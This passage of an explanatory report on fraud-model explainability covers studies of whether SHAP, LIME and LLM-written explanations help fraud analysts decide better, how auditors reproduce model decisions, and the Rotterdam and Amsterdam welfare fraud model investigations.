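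Short rules can also be obscure. Some of Krishnamoorthy's use products with no medical meaning, such as cholesterol multiplied by the numeric code for a heart test. The features that fraud teams build can also make a simple model hard to read. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a bank model with 87 features, including each cardholder's spending over the past hour, day and week compared with their usual behaviour. An analyst can understand any one of these, but a sudden shopping spree changes all three, so an EBM would split its effect across three curves. On the public card dataset, an EBM can draw a clean curve for V14, but the curve is no use to an analyst because V14 is an anonymous mixture of the original features.

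Pair terms are even harder to read. With 87 features there are 3,741 possible pairs. Fazel and colleagues allowed only 20, but that still leaves an auditor 20 surfaces to check as well as the curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces EBMs learn are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's alternative forces every surface into the shape of a single smooth hill. On six datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of models with only one-feature curves and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs.

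## What happened when fraud analysts were shown explanations

Researchers test whether explanations lead to better or faster decisions by giving people similar alerts with and without explanations. Four such studies, all using feature attributions, found no reliable gain in accuracy. Two of them, conducted at the online retailer whose random forest scores orders from 0 to 1000, are the closest evidence on how fraud analysts use explanations of a tree model.

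### Students judging simplified alerts

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested 159 people, mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed predictions from a random forest that used five census facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The "alerts" were people the forest predicted to earn more than that, and the students judged whether each prediction was correct. The task has the same form as alert review, though it didn't involve fraud.

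Each student judged the same ten alerts twice, first with the person's details and the forest's score, then with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 0.59 without SHAP and 0.61 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. An equivalence test also ruled out a difference larger than five percentage points, the threshold the researchers chose. However, the result covers only ten alerts, and students may have tended to repeat their first answers.

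The students wrote about their reasoning afterwards. Apart from the person's details, they mentioned the forest's score most often. When the SHAP values made sense to them, they took this as a sign that the prediction was right. When the values didn't, they mentally adjusted the score. One group discounted a low score because a capital gain had lowered it, which seemed backwards to them. Explanations are supposed to encourage this kind of checking, but it didn't make the students noticeably more accurate.

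A second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, and used predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. Participants saw each alert only once, either with or without SHAP values. Again there was no significant difference in correct answers, but this result is much less informative because the 95% interval ran from SHAP halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The explanations did affect what people noticed. For one pupil, 11 of 29 replies mentioned absences when SHAP highlighted them, compared with 2 of 20 when it didn't.

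### Three fraud analysts and a half-fraudulent sample

Jesus and colleagues had three professional analysts, who normally review the retailer's orders, work through 1,300 real orders from its review band in three stages. In the first stage the analysts saw only the order data, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

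| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Mean time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

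The agreement column shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the analysts always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

With the score, the analysts worked 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to about the level of a coin toss on this sample. Explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The largest was 8.7 points, and the study was sized to detect differences of 15. The drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because a drop this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the score had no effect. The researchers counted it as significant because they had set the cut-off at 10%.

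The agreement figures are even weaker evidence, because they come only from the roughly one-eighth of each sample that all three analysts reviewed. The analysts agreed with one another most when using LIME, although they rated it the least helpful method for deciding quickly.

### The same retailer at its real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues went back to the same three analysts and made the test more like their job. The orders had the review band's real fraud rate of 15%, and the analysts could escalate an order, as they normally can. The test had seven arms, each with 500 orders reviewed under a different condition. Five arms matched the earlier study, and two were placebos. One placebo explanation listed six features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

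The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. For example, analysts might review 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. With the cost weights described earlier, each of the 85 honest orders is worth $400, including the customer's future business, so the possible revenue is $34,000. Approving everything would lose $300 on each fraudulent order, or 13.2% of possible revenue. Rejecting everything would lose $80 on each honest order, or 20%.

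| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
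| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

None of the differences in lost revenue was significant, even under different cost assumptions. The score raised accuracy by almost six points because the analysts rejected fewer legitimate orders, while the share of fraud they caught barely changed. The retailer loses much less from a wrongly rejected order than from an approved fraudulent one, so most of the accuracy gain had little financial value.

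Analysts took about 16 seconds longer per order with TreeSHAP explanations than with the score alone, and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. These averages count ten minutes for every escalated order. With TreeSHAP, the analysts escalated about five more orders out of 500, which accounts for six of the 16 seconds, and the other ten are extra time at the screen. Fewer escalations also account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

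Analysts made no better decisions with real explanations than with placebos. They could tell the two apart, however, and rated the quality of their information far lower with the placebos. They rated it even lower than when they had only the order data, although the placebo screens still showed that data.

The analysts were more confident when they saw the real explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. If the retailer had chosen a method by the analysts' confidence, it would have chosen LIME, which also had the highest revenue loss, though the difference in loss could be due to chance.

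### Why the two retailer studies disagree

In the earlier study, the score lowered analysts' accuracy by 11 points, and explanations seemed to recover some of that loss. In the later study, the score raised accuracy by almost six points, so there was no loss to recover. The difference in fraud rates is an obvious possible cause. Analysts who are used to seeing 15% fraud approve most orders, which leads to many errors when half the sample is fraudulent. Approving every order would be right 50% of the time in the first sample and 85% of the time in the second, which is more accurate than any of the seven arms.

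This appears to explain most of the gap for every group except the score-only one. In the earlier study, analysts with order data only caught 35.9% of the fraud and wrongly rejected 15.7% of honest orders. At a 15% fraud rate, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of 77.0% (0.15 × 0.359 + 0.85 × 0.843), almost the same as the 76.6% in the later study. The three explanation groups would reach between 78% and 81%, also close to their later results. The score-only group would reach only 72%, compared with 82% in the later study.

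So the two studies' results differ almost entirely in how well the analysts did with the score alone. The earlier study measured this on 200 orders. If those orders were unusually hard, or the analysts needed time to get used to the score, their apparent recovery with explanations may only have been a return to normal. Differences in the rules also matter a little, because the later study counted every escalated order as correctly decided.

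Both studies also ran the conditions in stages, so the effect of an explanation is mixed up with the effects of practice and fatigue. In the later study, the analysts approved 72% of orders in the data-only arm, 81% with the score and about 86% in the two placebo arms, which came last. They may have become more willing to approve orders as the experiment went on, which would lower the share of fraud caught in every explanation arm, whatever the explanations contained.

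TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations before they saw the placebos, which would make TreeSHAP look slow by comparison. This is less of a problem for the comparison with the score alone, because practice should have made the analysts faster in the later stages, yet they slowed down when TreeSHAP was added. The time saved by the score is probably overstated, because the analysts had more practice by the time they saw it.

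### Eight versions of Shapley values

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided the problem of stages by assigning explanations at random from case to case. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 participants and compared no explanation with eight definitions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

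The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For accuracy, they ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was distinguishable from 1. For confidence, three definitions had odds ratios clearly above 1: conditional values (1.58), values based on counterfactual cases (1.55) and values that replace unknown features with their average (1.49). Median review times hardly changed for most definitions.

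Clarity ratings depended on the definition too. Participants found explanations clearest when the calculation drew a value for each unknown feature separately from past cases, and most confusing when it replaced unknown features with zero. Automatic tests, such as measuring how the prediction changes as a program removes the top features, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or reassuring. A firm can use such tests to catch an unfaithful explanation, but not to choose the one analysts will understand best.

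Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. The main results pool five datasets, one on fraud and the others on maternal health, credit, income and home loans. Half of the models were logistic regressions and the rest were LightGBM. The statistical analysis adjusts for dataset and model, but the odds ratios are still averages over all these tasks, so they don't show what a fraud analyst would do with an explanation of a tree ensemble.

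Five of the paper's seven authors work at the fraud detection vendor Feedzai, and both retailer studies also have several Feedzai authors. A vendor gains little by reporting that explanations don't improve decisions, so commercial interest is unlikely to have produced the result. The larger concern is that most of the evidence on fraud comes from one company's network and the same three analysts.

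### Rising confidence and automation bias

Because analysts' confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst who feels surer may stop looking for evidence that the model is wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide a drop in how many of the model's mistakes analysts catch. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 orders. Without explanations, an analyst agrees with it on 72 of those 80 and overrules it on 8 of the 20 mistakes, making 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the analyst agrees on 76 of the 80 but overrules only 4 of the 20 mistakes, which is also 80 correct decisions. To detect the drop, a study has to report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

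The available results don't settle whether analysts relied too much on the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth. The participants may have trusted the score when it was wrong, or the same cases may have been hard for both the model and the people. At the retailer, analysts became more confident but didn't escalate fewer orders, so their extra confidence didn't visibly change how they worked.

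Experts don't always defer to a model. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, watched six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency use a tool that ranks sexual offences by how likely the same person is to have committed them. Eye-tracking showed the analysts looked at the features behind each ranking. They also often checked the predictions against a table of offenders' behaviour that didn't depend on the model. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, and people may check more carefully when researchers are in the room.

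### How large a gain the studies could have missed

A study that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. For a comparison of two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of orders needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If accuracy is 82% without explanations and 85% with them, n is about 2,400 orders per arm. With 500 orders per arm, as in the later retailer study, a test can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

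The study was even less able to detect differences in how much fraud analysts caught. At a 15% fraud rate, each arm contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, enough to detect a difference of roughly 23 percentage points. The drop from 49% caught with the score to 38% with TreeSHAP could easily be due to chance. The study could also have missed an equally large improvement, which would have been valuable to the retailer.

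Even a small improvement in fraud detection could justify the extra review time. If an analyst's time costs $40 an hour, the extra 16 seconds with TreeSHAP cost about 18 cents per order. Preventing one more fraud on a $200 order saves the retailer about $600 by the researchers' weights. The explanation would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one more such fraud in every 3,400 reviews, an effect far too small for any of these studies to detect. But if the team has more alerts than it can handle, the extra time also means fewer reviews. At the average times in the study, the same staff would review 24% fewer orders with TreeSHAP, and the orders they never reached could include more fraud than the explanations helped them catch.

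The slowdown is better supported than anything the study found about accuracy, but the researchers put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at almost 70%, below the usual target of 80%. They reported no such figure for lost revenue.

The study of Shapley definitions collected 3,735 reviews, but they cover nine conditions, or about 415 reviews each if the split was even. That is too few to estimate the effect on accuracy precisely. For one typical definition, the odds ratio for accuracy was 1.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between about 74% and 86%.

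Given these results, standard attributions are unlikely to have a large benefit in settings like these, but they could have a small benefit or a small harm. More reviews by the same three analysts would make the estimate for them more precise, but wouldn't show whether newly hired analysts gain more from explanations than experienced ones.

### What the analysts asked for

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts afterwards, and their answers suggest that averages may hide differences in how analysts use explanations. One analyst stopped using the explanations when they didn't make sense and found that this made the work much faster. Another carefully read and double-checked each one, but expected to get faster as trust grew. The third found them useful for identifying parts of the order to check more closely.

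The analysts wanted explanations that they could check against the rest of the order and that showed whether the reasons matched their team's past decisions. They also wanted to know how often similar explanations had been right. A list of six red and green features gives none of this. A display could add a line such as "of the last 200 orders where this was the main reason, 31 were fraudulent", which would help an analyst decide how much weight to give that reason.

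One analyst asked for all the important information to be in one window, to avoid scrolling. The software could use the attribution to rearrange the screen instead of adding to it. For example, it could put the device history and the delivery address at the top if the device and the address had moved the score most. The extra ten seconds at the screen suggest that the analysts in the experiment read the explanation as well as the order, so a layout that replaced some of their searching might save time. That layout could also lead them to overlook evidence that the model doesn't use.

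The analysts also said that their normal work includes regular feedback on their mistakes. They got none during the experiment, so they could not learn when to trust an explanation.

### Simulated analysts and similar past cases

Because analysts' time is scarce, Martin, Chen and colleagues (*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, 2023) tried replacing the analysts with a program. For each explanation method, they trained a random forest on 1,000 of the retailer's orders to predict fraud from what an analyst would see (the order's details, the model's score and the six listed features). They measured the revenue each forest's decisions would lose on 500 other orders.

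| Information | Simulated analyst | Simulated analyst without order details | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | – | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 15.2% | 11.6% |

(The score-only figure for the real analysts is slightly higher than the 8.9% above because Martin and colleagues recalculated it.)

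The differences in the first column could be due to chance, which matches the result with real analysts. In the second column, where the program saw only the score and the explanation, it did much worse with LIME than in the first column but hardly worse with TreeInterpreter. This finding is more useful, because a retailer that wanted to show analysts a short summary first could rule out LIME without running a trial.

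The simulation can't replace a trial with real analysts, though. An attribution contains almost no new information about the order, so any benefit to a person comes mainly from saving attention, which a program doesn't need to do. A program also can't become overconfident. On single orders, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's own score did.

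Another kind of explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. For a $900 order from a new device, the screen might list the ten most similar earlier orders and show that eight of them were fraud. Some groups in the student experiments did something like this unprompted, using the known answer for a similar person as evidence. Weerts and colleagues proposed the approach for fraud alerts in a separate 2019 paper, which Jesus and colleagues cite as an evaluation that simulated human behaviour. The approach is also close to what the retailer's analysts asked for.

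Showing analysts similar past cases requires a definition of "similar", and orders that are similar by the model's measure may look unrelated to a person. Rejected orders also have no reliable label, and if the software leaves them out, the remaining examples will make risky orders look safer than they are.

### Money laundering and explanations written by language models

Since 2025, several teams have replaced bar charts with written explanations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A LightGBM model with 280 features scores each customer, and TreeSHAP finds the ten features that moved the score most. A language model then turns these into a short description of the warning signs. Its instructions limit it to those ten features,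 require it to name the feature behind each warning sign and forbid speculation.

After the bank introduced the system, the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules rose from 61% to 89%, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. If analysts reviewed every alert, confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. But the bank previously used fixed rules, so the gain could come entirely from the better model rather than the explanations. Analysts told the bank that the written explanations were easier to use than SHAP charts, but the researchers didn't compare decisions made with and without them.

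Another weakness of the confirmation rate is that analysts read a fluent explanation of why the customer looks like a mule before they confirm an alert. If the explanation persuades them to confirm a doubtful case, the rate rises and the system looks more accurate. A fairer test would have someone who hasn't seen the explanation judge the case, or would rely on later events such as a police seizure order.

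Na, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, showed 24 professionals with relevant experience two suspicious cryptocurrency cases. Each case came with two explanations, one listing features and one describing in plain language how the money moved and which known laundering pattern it matched. The professionals rated the plain-language version higher for trust, usefulness, clarity and several other qualities. The study did not measure their decisions, and the retailer's analysts had also given better ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

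A language model can also turn a correct attribution into a false sentence. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) list invented facts, weak sourcing and reasons that don't match the decision as the main risks of using language models on money-laundering alerts. Their system requires a citation for each claim and lists contradicting or missing evidence separately. It also changes small details of a case and checks that the recommendation and the reasons change to match. For example, if the explanation blames a new device, it should no longer do so when the system replaces that device with a familiar one.

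### How to run a better trial

A fraud team could improve on these studies without much more work if it wants to know whether explanations are worth showing. The later retailer study split 3,500 reviews among seven arms. With only two arms, the score alone and the score with one explanation, the same number of reviews would be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 3.5 points. Detecting a three-point difference would take 4,800 reviews, which at a minute each is 80 hours of work, or 27 hours for each of three analysts.

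The software should decide at random whether each order comes with an explanation, so that practice and fatigue affect both arms equally. If constant switching confuses analysts, they can work in short blocks, with some starting in each arm. A larger organisation can also randomise by analyst, so that habits learned from explanations don't carry over to orders without them. This requires dozens of analysts, because the comparison is between people.

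The orders should come from the real queue at its real fraud rate. Past orders with known outcomes are the safest choice for a placebo arm, since nobody should decide live cases with a misleading explanation. But the team has to drop past orders that the retailer rejected, because their outcomes are unknown, and this removes some of the most obvious fraud. In a live trial, the retailer can check whether rejected orders were fraudulent by having senior analysts contact a random sample of those customers.

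Before the trial starts, the team should choose one main measure, such as money lost per order plus the cost of the analysts' time. It should also decide the smallest gain that would justify showing the explanation and the largest loss it would tolerate. With those limits set, an equivalence test like the one Weerts and colleagues used can show whether any difference is too small to matter. The team should also check in advance whether it has enough orders to detect the smallest worthwhile gain.

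To measure automation bias, the team should report analysts' accuracy separately for orders the model got right and orders it got wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of cybersecurity alerts, counts how often people change their first judgement after reading an explanation. A fraud team could split this count into changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Asking for a first judgement may make analysts more careful or less willing to change their answer, so the team should ask for it on only some orders.

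Confidence ratings are still worth collecting if the team checks them against results. If analysts are right on 90% of the orders they feel sure about without explanations, but only 80% with explanations, the explanations have made their confidence less reliable.

Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts a training period and a performance review in each arm, and counting only later decisions. They found that some analysts checked the listed feature values more thoroughly than they might have in live work, so the instructions should ask everyone to work at their normal pace.

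## Auditing a fraud model

An analyst has about a minute for each order, but an auditor can spend weeks on one model and run it on any case, real or invented. Auditors therefore depend much less on feature attributions. They can rescore thousands of people with one fact changed, or compare the scores with what investigators later found. How much they can learn depends on what the organisation gives them, as the welfare fraud models of the Dutch cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam show.

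### What to ask for

The model file is the most important item, because without it nobody can score a new case. It isn't enough by itself, though:

| Item | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|
| Model file, its version and the software that runs it | Scoring cases and searching the trees |
| Code that calculates the features | Seeing how raw records, including missing ones, become inputs |
| Feature definitions | Knowing what each value means |
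| Training data with outcomes | Seeing whom the model learned from and who decided the labels |
| Thresholds, with the dates they changed | Turning a score into the action that followed |
| Log of past cases, with inputs, scores and staff decisions | Reproducing decisions |
| Explainer settings (method, background cases, random seed) | Recomputing the reasons that staff saw |

Auditors need to know what each feature means. Rotterdam's model had a variable for the language a person speaks, with numerical codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted it didn't know what that meant. According to Lighthouse Reports, people with that code were over-represented among the highest scores. Anyone with the model file could measure the code's effect, but nobody could justify that effect without knowing what the code meant.

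The explainer settings let an auditor rerun some explanations with an independent background sample, in case the firm chose a misleading one.

### Reproducing a past score

Before testing anything else, the auditor should check that these files produced the decisions. The auditor takes a random sample of past cases, loads the model version in use on each date, runs it on the logged inputs and compares the result with the recorded score. The auditor then applies that day's threshold and checks that the resulting action matches the recorded one. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 will reveal it about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

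Tree models suit this test because the same inputs always reach the same leaves. Recovering the inputs is usually harder. Suppose the retailer's two-question tree scored a $900 order from a new device 0.80 in March, and the auditor rebuilds the order's features from the customer database in September. If the customer has kept using the device, it now counts as familiar and the order scores 0. Even with the same tree, the auditor can't reproduce the decision unless the system saved the inputs as they stood in March.

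Features that count links between accounts have the same problem. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* includes the number of different accounts that have sent money to the recipient, counted over the whole dataset, including payments made after the one being scored. The paper discloses this, and it is acceptable in a research comparison, but a live system couldn't have known about the later payments. An auditor who rebuilt a bank's features this way would get scores that the bank never produced.

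Some decisions also depend on other people's scores. Rotterdam ranked all its welfare recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores, so an auditor needs that year's full list of scores to reproduce one person's selection.

### Stored explanations and reproducible decisions

If a bank's log stores a picture of the SHAP chart an analyst saw but not the model version, inputs and background cases, an auditor can read the explanation but can't check whether it matched the model. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* defines auditability as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. It distinguishes this from regulatory compliance and from proof that the explanations are good.

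The paper's system uses an XGBoost model to score simulated mobile payments and sends those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to an agent based on a language model. The agent looks up the payment's details, its score and five largest SHAP values, the accounts' links to other accounts, and similar past cases. It then gives a verdict with written reasons, and the system stores everything the agent retrieved and wrote.

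One stored case is a withdrawal of 411,566.70 that the model scored 0.677. Both of its largest SHAP values pointed to fraud, and the agent called the score the strongest evidence. The agent still judged the withdrawal legitimate because the most similar legitimate payment was closer (distance 0.014) than the most similar fraudulent one (0.072). The withdrawal was fraudulent. The record lets an auditor find the exact step that went wrong, which the verdict alone would not, but the agent's reasons read as smoothly as they would have for a correct decision.

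On 60 such cases, half of them fraudulent, the agent was right 39 times. Treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud would have been right 43 times. The agent disagreed with that rule in eight cases, correcting two errors and introducing six. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse, since a result at least that bad would occur about one time in seven if each were decided by a coin toss. The agent gave coherent written reasons for all six errors it introduced, so coherent reasons don't guarantee a correct decision.

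The two stages also need different records. An auditor can reproduce the XGBoost score from the inputs and the model file. The agent may word its answer differently on a second run, or even reach another verdict, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Its stored transcript therefore shows only what it did on one run. To measure how stable its verdicts are, an auditor could give it the same stored evidence 20 times and count how often the verdict changes.

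### Testing for shortcuts and checking outcomes

A suspiciously good result should be tested separately. In the same paper, an early version of the XGBoost model ranked fraud almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.998 out of 1. The researchers found that the sender's balance changed by almost exactly the payment amount in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments. The simulator that generated the data caused this pattern, which real fraud would be unlikely to show.

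Dropping the feature that measured this mismatch wasn't enough, because the trees could rebuild it from the sender's balances and the amount. The researchers also had to remove the two balance fields, which reduced average precision to 0.768. The same can happen when a developer deletes nationality from a fraud model but leaves in the features that reveal it. An auditor should therefore ask for a retrained model and test whether the pattern is gone.

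Other tests require investigation results. With these, the auditor can check whether the model finds more fraud than random selection or the process it replaced, and whether it wrongly flags some groups more often than others. These comparisons are most reliable when the organisation also investigates some randomly chosen cases, because otherwise it does not learn which frauds the model missed.

### Rotterdam: the importance list, then the model

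Rotterdam developed its model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Its training data came from past investigations, and the "fraud" label covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches of the rules. Investigators could check bank statements or visit people's homes, and small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

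According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists sent more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, but only Rotterdam, out of dozens of cities, was willing to share the code behind its algorithm. The city first handed over the training code, a list of variables and their importance, its own evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. These showed that age was the most important variable, with nearly three times the impact of the next one, and that about 20 variables concerned language.

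The list couldn't show whether being young raised or lowered a score, or how many people the language variables pushed over the threshold. Lighthouse needed the model file to measure these effects, and the city handed it over only later, when it faced possible court action.

The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each variable. The page's source code contained the real records, without names, which the city hadn't meant to disclose. Lighthouse kept them for its analysis, so it now had both a model and the records of roughly 13,000 people to run through it.

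For each variable, Lighthouse copied the whole dataset and changed that variable for everyone. To test gender, for example, it made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and kept all other variables the same. It then scored both copies and counted how many people were above the cutoff for the top 10% of scores in the original data. About 11.3% of the "women" and 9.0% of the "men" were above it, so women were 1.25 times as likely to be scored as high-risk.

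Lighthouse also compared the real groups without changing anything, and the two methods gave different answers:

| Attribute | Real groups compared | Only this attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score about 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times their expected share of high scores | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to score high | More than 1.5 times as likely |

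Parenthood itself explains only a small part of the parents' high scores. The rest comes from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Being female also raised scores, but other characteristics of the women in the data lowered them, offsetting about half of the increase. An auditor who only compared averages would therefore have underestimated the penalty for being female.

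Auditors need to change overlapping variables together. When Lighthouse set all the language variables to poor Dutch for everyone, people were 2.22 times as likely to score high as when it set them to strong Dutch. Changing age alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Changing combinations of characteristics had larger effects. When Lighthouse gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the cutoff, over five times as many as when it gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

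Changing one fact at a time can also produce impossible records, such as a parent with no children. Lighthouse found more than 130 dependencies between variables in the city's code and data, and changed the linked variables together. Some unlikely records probably remained, such as people over 60 with a young child. A second run on artificial records that resembled the real ones gave mostly similar results.

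### What the Rotterdam data couldn't show

Lighthouse could show that the model raised a woman's score because she was a woman. But the records didn't include the outcomes of investigations, so Lighthouse couldn't tell whether women with a score of 0.6 had broken the rules less often than men with the same score, or compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men.

Even with outcomes, the training data would have been a poor guide. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some were included because of anonymous tips, others because of campaigns against particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but the data had only 52. The model's strongest variable was therefore least reliable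 for the age group that scored highest.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, 1,000 investigations would find about 315 breaches instead of 210, and 685 people would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the 50% figure suggests, but neither assessment justifies home visits.

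Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it hadn't used it. The city says similar internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove, and it stopped using the model in 2021. It accepted Lighthouse's overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The results apply to the version used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and about 70% of the variables matched those of the 2017–2018 version.

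### Amsterdam: a readable model with outcome data

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems by using an explainable boosting machine, which adds up one readable curve per feature. The model had only 15 features, and none of them was gender, nationality or ethnic background. Welfare applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and reject a higher share of those it investigated.

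Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model before using it. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The test showed how many people in each group the model had wrongly flagged. Rotterdam never released the equivalent figures.

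The answer to whether the model was biased depends on what one divides that number by. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
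| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last one against Dutch applicants. They disagree because the share of applicants with nothing worth investigating differs between the groups. Dividing the second row by the third puts it at about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If a better model caught 70% of the applications worth investigating in both groups, and wrongly flagged 30% of the rest in both, 32.6% of its alerts about Dutch applicants would still be wrong, against 22.4% for non-Dutch applicants.

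Improving a bad model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But when the groups really differ, no imperfect model can close all the gaps. The labels also came from caseworkers' judgement, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect how staff treated them.

The city chose the second measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace had different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants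 less often than Dutch ones.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse for the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had tried to fix.

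From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

Lighthouse suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients, so the model predicted far too many problems. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The pilot lasted only three months, so some of the reversal may have been due to chance.

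### What readability added

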